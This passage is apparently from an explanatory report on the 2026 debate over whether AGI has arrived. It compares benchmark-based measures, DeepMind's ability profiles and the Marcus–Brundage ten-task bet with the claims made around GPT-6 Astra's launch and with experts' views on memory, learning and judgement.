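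Fourati's own measure averages M(*p*) over every *p* from −1 to 1, so the score doesn't depend on a single exponent. The made-up system would score about 63%. GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with 58% on the arithmetic mean (one point higher than the figure Hendrycks and colleagues give), and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with 27%.

The 24% is less precise than it looks because it depends on how zeros are treated. A geometric or harmonic mean is zero whenever any score is zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% instead would give about 39%. Either choice is defensible, because the tests can't record a memory score between zero and 10%.

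Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. But scores on ARC-AGI-2 depend on how hard its designers made the puzzles, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

The measure is more useful for showing developers where an improvement would matter most. Fourati considers a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would rise only three points, to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

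### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues' framework, from March 2026, also has ten abilities, but the list is different and they don't combine the results into one score. Eight of the abilities are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic abilities at once. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but recommend measuring it separately.

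To evaluate a system, examiners first give it a wide range of tasks for each ability. The tasks should be secret, and an independent body should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large, representative sample of adults attempts the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the examiners calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each ability. The result is a profile such as "better than 95% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning".

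According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores below the human median on even one ability has significant cognitive weaknesses. Most people would also have significant weaknesses by this standard. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. The standard makes sense for a product that millions of people will use for different purposes, but it is too strict as a test of whether an AI system is as general as a typical person.

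So far, the framework has led to new tests more than to results. In March, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five abilities that existing benchmarks cover worst, including metacognition. GAUGE won one of the four grand prizes, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), a press release from the winners' company, Eros Innovation. The test checks whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure, since a model may report low confidence and then answer anyway. Its designers ran it on eight leading models. A full profile would also need results for the other nine abilities and results from a human sample for comparison.

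### Is there a general factor in AI?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. This is why an IQ score can help predict abilities that the test didn't cover. If AI systems had a similar factor, one number might summarize their abilities reasonably well too.

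Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a general factor in the benchmark scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had results on all five main tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single factor explained 90% of the variation in these 19 models' scores, far more than a single factor explains in people's test scores.

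Scores rise together partly because newer models are better at almost everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer compared each model's score with the score expected from its release date. The factor still explained 77% of the variation. He also cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which found a figure of 66%. Models that are unusually good for their time on one of these tests therefore tend to be good on the others.

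The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. The factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the next six months. Krakauer thinks the drop came from companies moving away from a shared approach and beginning to specialise. The figure later fell to 64% on a smaller set of four tests, but that result comes from only four models. His statistical checks did not confirm a second factor in any period that had enough models to test.

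Krakauer also argues that the general factor conceals trade-offs, such as one between knowledge and programming. After he removed the factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative. But removing it makes negative correlations very likely. Subtracting a model's general level from its five scores leaves numbers that add up to nearly zero, so a model that is above its own level on one test has to be below it on another. Five equally variable numbers that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25 even if there is no trade-off, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

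A bigger problem is that all five tests consist of written questions, and none covers hearing, vision or long-term memory. Human *g* is informative because very different abilities are correlated in people, whereas GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. Krakauer's factor doesn't reveal gaps like that. It also doesn't show that intelligence has a single cause inside the models, since training on much the same internet text could also make their scores rise together. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call what they found "achievement". A total score therefore predicts an AI system's untested abilities much less well than an IQ score predicts a person's.

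### Can notes replace memory?

Deployed agents almost always use some outside memory. The harness may save notes, search old files or put a long history back into the model's working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Rereading a long history takes a lot of computation, can overload the model and, in their view, stops working when a task depends on weeks of experience. They don't consider retrieving facts from a database a substitute for learning. They suggest that real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training.

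Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees a similar gap. In February 2026 he said AGI would require systems that keep learning from experience, whereas current models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026).

Other researchers would count a model's notes toward its score. Burnell and colleagues want to measure what the whole system can do, whatever mechanism it uses. Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. If GPT-5 had received full marks for memory storage by using notes, and internet search had stopped it from inventing facts, its total would have risen from 57% to 71%.

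Notes work well for facts and explicit rules, such as a customer's promise to pay on Friday or the steps of a cipher. If the harness shows the model the right note at the right time, the result is much the same as if the model had remembered. Agents in Vending-Bench 2 ran a business for a simulated year this way, and GPT-6 Astra did far better at ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its earlier work.

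Finding the right note is harder. An agent that writes 2,000 words of notes a day will have half a million after 250 working days, which is slow and expensive to reread before every decision. It can search them instead, but only if it suspects there is something to find. When a customer calls about a new bathroom, an experienced plumber may remember at once that the last job ended in a dispute over the bill, but an agent might not think to check its notes. Hendrycks and colleagues test for this kind of recall by checking whether a system still follows a user's preferences a week later without a reminder.

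Skills that come from practice are the hardest to replace with written notes. A plumber who has repaired hundreds of boilers may recognise a failing pump by its sound, but a beginner won't learn to do the same from a note to "listen for a rattle". A model whose weights don't change has to work from its notes every time, like a very able beginner with a good manual. New versions arrive every few months and may be better at the job, but they usually won't have learned from a particular firm's private work.

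How much an agent's missing memory matters depends on the job. In bookkeeping, much of what a new employee learns may be rules and facts that an agent could write down. A direct test would give an agent and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for three months, with the same note-taking tools. If both made fewer mistakes as they wrote down the rules, but only the employee kept improving after that, the agent's notes would not have made up for its missing memory.

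## The claim of September 2026 that AGI has arrived

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he thought the company had reached AGI. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

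Brockman hedged more than the headlines suggested. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he expected Astra, the model before it or the model after it to cross "most people's AGI threshold". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim that AGI had arrived, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before.

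AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's definition, systems generally smarter than humans. But that phrase is the reporter's wording in The Next Web's launch-day article, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), and OpenAI's Charter defines AGI differently. Brockman had come closer to a definition in the spring, when he put OpenAI "70 to 80%" of the way to AI that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. In the Stratechery interview, he named computer use as the ability that had now crossed the threshold for him.

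Huang had made the claim before, by a different measure. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved (Fortune, 2026). He had in mind an app that is briefly popular and then fades, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. In August he called the AGI milestone senseless, according to TechSpot. None of this appeared in the September post. Gary Marcus responded to the post within hours, saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

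### The argument in *Nature*

Four scholars at the University of California San Diego made a much more careful case seven months before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the language models of the time already had general intelligence. They look for breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They assume that people have general intelligence, so they reject any requirement that an ordinary person would fail. Johnson lists four such requirements in the university's account of the comment.

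The first is perfection. Models invent facts, but people have false memories and biases, and we still consider them intelligent. A single error therefore doesn't refute the claim that AGI has arrived. This argument is weaker for errors that persist after correction. A new clerk who is corrected after misfiling an invoice will usually file the next one correctly, but a model loses the correction by the next session unless its harness has saved a note.

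Chen and colleagues also reject universality as a requirement, since no individual can do every mental task. A nurse can't draft a merger agreement, but she could have learned to, and critics think human generality lies in this capacity to learn. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that high scores on well-known tasks don't establish it. Astra's later success at unfamiliar games answers part of this objection, but only for games that last minutes.

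They also argue that an intelligent system doesn't have to resemble a human being. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so a working body can't be essential. The strongest objection is that we can infer much less from an achievement by a machine built on other principles than from the same achievement by a person. We can safely assume that a student who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad remembers yesterday's conversation, because nearly everyone does. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics but none for long-term memory storage on the scale devised by Hendrycks and colleagues.

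The philosopher Ed Feser, quoted in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, raises the more basic objection that evidence from behaviour can never distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation of it. If he is right, that matters a great deal for whether machines think, but little for whether they are AGI under the definitions of Hendrycks and colleagues, ARC Prize or OpenAI. Those definitions all concern what a system can do, so a perfect simulation of intelligence would meet them.

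The last requirement they reject is superintelligence, and this is the hardest step to fault. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas makes the similar point that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, so a system's ability is separate from its generality. However, the definition in OpenAI's Charter does require AGI to outperform people.

Chen and colleagues propose three increasingly demanding levels of evidence for general intelligence. A system reaches the first by holding an adequate conversation, and in one Turing test people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. To reach the expert level, it must win olympiad gold medals, solve PhD-level problems in several fields and show competent practical reasoning. The superhuman level involves revolutionary scientific discoveries, which they don't require for general intelligence because hardly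 any human makes one. They judged in February that the leading models had reached the first two levels.

A cascade is only useful if a system that reaches a high level can be trusted at the lower ones, and events since February are evidence against that. AI has now settled several famous open problems in mathematics, which arguably belong at the top level. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 failed at practical reasoning, which is supposed to come earlier, when it kept paying to advertise a business that was plainly losing money.

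Chen and colleagues also accuse sceptics of conceding each success and then predicting failure at the next step. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quotes them calling this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Musser agrees that researchers used to raise the standard whenever a machine met it, as with chess and Go. Quattrociocchi and colleagues instead accuse others of weakening the meaning of AGI until current systems fit it. Another reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

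There is some truth in both accusations. A sceptic who invents a new test only after a model passes the old one never risks being proved wrong. But it can be reasonable to change a test after seeing how a machine passes it. GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in conversation, but few employers would have trusted it with their accounts on that basis. The fairest remedy is to write the tests down in advance and not change them afterwards.

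### Astra and the older tests

Researchers have proposed such tests for decades. A week after Astra's launch, AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared the system with many of these tests. The list begins with Alan Turing's imitation game. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something its designers can't explain. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and in the Robot Student Test, a machine has to enrol at a university and earn a degree. To pass the Nilsson Employment Test, machines must be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

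Nobody has run most of these tests on Astra. The comparison's only evidence for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test comes from earlier GPT models. The coffee test requires a robot, which Astra is not, and would be irrelevant under any definition of AGI that excludes physical work. The employment test is much closer to the definition in OpenAI's Charter, and its nearest modern equivalents are tests such as the Remote Labor Index, for which Astra has no published score.

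AGI Society had a list of benchmark scores to compare with the old proposals. The list includes 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a quiz of expert questions; and Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came out within days of the AGI claims, but a stronger internal model had found it.

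AGI Society concludes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. The computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts there will ever be a single test, because AGI is meant to be general. He told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

One of the tests AGI Society includes has the advantage that it was fixed in advance. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet on ten tasks. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. If AI systems can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

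The rules are fairly generous to AI. Judges may count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it, and each task may use about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The rules allow some tailoring, but not ten completely separate systems. The tasks involve no physical work.

No panel has judged the tasks yet. The table compares them with the evidence published so far.

| Task | Evidence from recent models | Status |
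|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it | No published trial | Untested |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it implies | No published trial on whole novels | Untested |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Fewer invented answers on factual tests | Untested |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Met for small, turn-based games |
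| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Praise from a legal software company | Untested |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Many large programs, but no trial of reliability | Not shown |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | None | Not shown |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | One short film by Claude Fable 5.2 | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | Mathematical results from unreleased models | Arguable |
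| Convert written proofs into a form a computer can check | Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof | Probably met |

The evidence is strongest for games and proofs. Astra played nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's levels more efficiently than people, though a commercial game with a large world and fast action would be a different challenge. Astra also converted the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, but the amended rules require a system to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. Nobody has published such a trial. The study that Torres describes also found a mismatch between the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean and the written one, which could count as a failure in a test of faithful conversion.

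Whether AI has made a Nobel-calibre discovery depends on how the judges interpret the phrase. The bet covers existing systems, so unreleased models seem to qualify. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took months of expert guidance, which rules it out. The Navier–Stokes proof needed less help, but 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, so a budget of $1 million would have allowed only about $1.14 per agent per hour. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture came from a single attempt, but Thomas Bloom's "moderated yes" about what mathematicians learned from it falls some way short of "paradigm-shifting".

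Invented facts are the main obstacle to AI writing obituaries and legal briefs. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's rate of such errors on OpenAI's own tests was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis found a fall from 92% to 51%. The two sets of figures are so far apart that they must measure different things, but both show a large improvement. Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, praised Astra's legal work in OpenAI's announcement. Nobody has published a count of invented cases in a set of Astra's briefs, though it would take little work.

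Even on a generous reading, current AI can do only three of the ten tasks. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, a brief automated news summary and therefore a weak source, reports that Marcus thinks Astra can do one or two. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he predicted in early 2025 that no single system would be able to do more than four by the end of that year.

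Eight out of ten is a very high standard for a person. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts and four test the limits of the most proficient people. Most well-educated adults would therefore score about four. A system that also scored four might be as general as they are, which supports Forrester's complaint that critics keep moving the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. Only the first four tasks in the table matter for a comparison with ordinary people, and three of them are untested.

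*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who thinks AI falls well short of the standard of a well-educated adult, "even though the models are astounding". Halperin had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This example may already be out of date, because GPT-5.6 was Astra's predecessor and Astra's designers concentrated on this kind of computer work.

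### Almost AGI

Some people hold a view between Huang's and Marcus's. They think the best models are close enough to AGI that a yes-or-no answer is misleading. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and described what it did in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defines AGI as AI that can match most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on computers. By that standard, he calls Fable "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

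Mollick's most ambitious request was for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. Fable read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had presented the plan at the end of a semester.

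Fable had started to schedule the work and planned to send requests for public records, but Mollick stopped at a demonstration. The systems it needed for daily operations weren't in place, and he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them something worthwhile. His experiment therefore shows that Fable can plan a business, but not whether it can run one. All five businesses that the same model ran for Andon Labs lost money, which suggests that his caution was sensible. Mollick thinks a few hours of human work a week might be enough for Fable to run the business.

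Fable's weaknesses in Mollick's other projects were mostly of taste and judgement. He asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but identified none of them itself. It also wrote an economics paper estimating that new company registrations in Colorado rose about 17% after the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the paper was close to a real contribution, but it ran to 182 pages because Fable responded to every criticism by adding an analysis and never cut anything. Fable also failed to register its plan publicly before starting, despite being told to do so.

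One enthusiast chose these examples, and no human did the same work for comparison. They are useful because they show that the remaining gap is in judgement. An editor or manager who supplied that judgement could get months of work from Fable in an afternoon, but someone who couldn't tell that a course was dull would publish it.

Others speak of "minimum viable AGI", borrowing from the software industry, where a minimum viable product is the simplest version worth releasing. On this view, a system qualifies once it is reasonable to call it AGI, even if many people still disagree. Supporters argue that a precise boundary becomes less useful as systems approach it, and some hope that using the word now will push governments to act. The main objection is that "general" only means something in contrast to "narrow", so if a system is excused from whatever it can't do, calling it AGI means no more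 than calling it a very useful tool. Announcing AGI early could also leave the public unimpressed and slower to believe a later warning.

### What Demis Hassabis thinks is missing

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, doesn't think AGI has arrived, but his forecasts have moved earlier. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, or between about 2030 and 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or a little earlier, and in October he named 2028 or 2029. He has admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027, though that is a different milestone.

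In an interview in April, Hassabis named the problems he wanted researchers to solve first. Models don't update their knowledge from new experience. They lose track of information over long conversations and tasks. They also reason inconsistently and may make an elementary mistake after solving a hard mathematical problem.

Brockman disagrees about the first two. He told Stratechery that whether a model stores memories in its weights or in written notes is a detail, as long as the whole system learns and adapts to its user. He added that people thought two years ago that agents would need to process enormous amounts of text at once, but that processing less text and keeping notes has worked surprisingly well. Notes work well for facts and plans, but Hassabis's argument is stronger for skills that come with practice.

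### Disputes about facts and disputes about the word

A long trial of agents alongside new employees could settle much of the disagreement between Brockman and Hassabis, but no experiment would settle some of the other disputes. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas argues that AGI began when models mastered language, because people could then ask them for an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet first. They could agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Agüera y Arcas judges intelligence by range and Bach by how efficiently a system learns.

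Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has been using Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. He also finds that it lacks a creative spark. But if AGI means human-level ability, matching Goertzel at his own work is some evidence that Astra qualifies.

The most important factual question is how well Astra's abilities hold up outside tests. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, was delighted by the notes Astra kept during the ARC-AGI-3 games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the ability shown in those notes is. He expects Astra to do best where answers can be checked, much as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would.

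It is also unclear how big a step Astra was. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and below Claude Fable 5.1, and that it fell in the rankings on the company's version of GDPval. If AGI arrived in September, either it came through abilities that the index hardly measures, such as computer use, or other models had already reached it. Two Stanford researchers also criticised OpenAI for changing published figures around the launch. For example, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both scores, at different levels of reasoning effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better run.

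Interest rates are indirect evidence of what investors believe about AGI in the economic sense. Halperin argues that if investors expected AI to raise growth sharply, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise by roughly one percentage point for every extra point of growth. Rates have risen three to four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to spending on data centres, but Astra hardly moved them. He also cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fall by an average of over a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Bond prices reflect investors' beliefs about growth, so they can't show whether Astra has the abilities of an educated adult.

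Nearly everyone in the argument stands to gain from one answer. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and expects to sell it hundreds of thousands more chips, according to The Next Web. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, which was raising about $3 billion and had built the data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. OpenAI benefits if customers believe that Astra is a historic advance, but it also has reasons for restraint. On the day of Huang's post, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

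Hassabis runs a competitor, so agreeing with Brockman would mean conceding a race. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to protect, but little money is at stake in his bet with Brundage, since both have promised to make their donations whoever wins. Chen and colleagues also see commercial pressure on the other side of the argument. They think industry leaders set the bar by what is profitable, and so demand more reliability and faster learning than anyone would require before calling a person intelligent.
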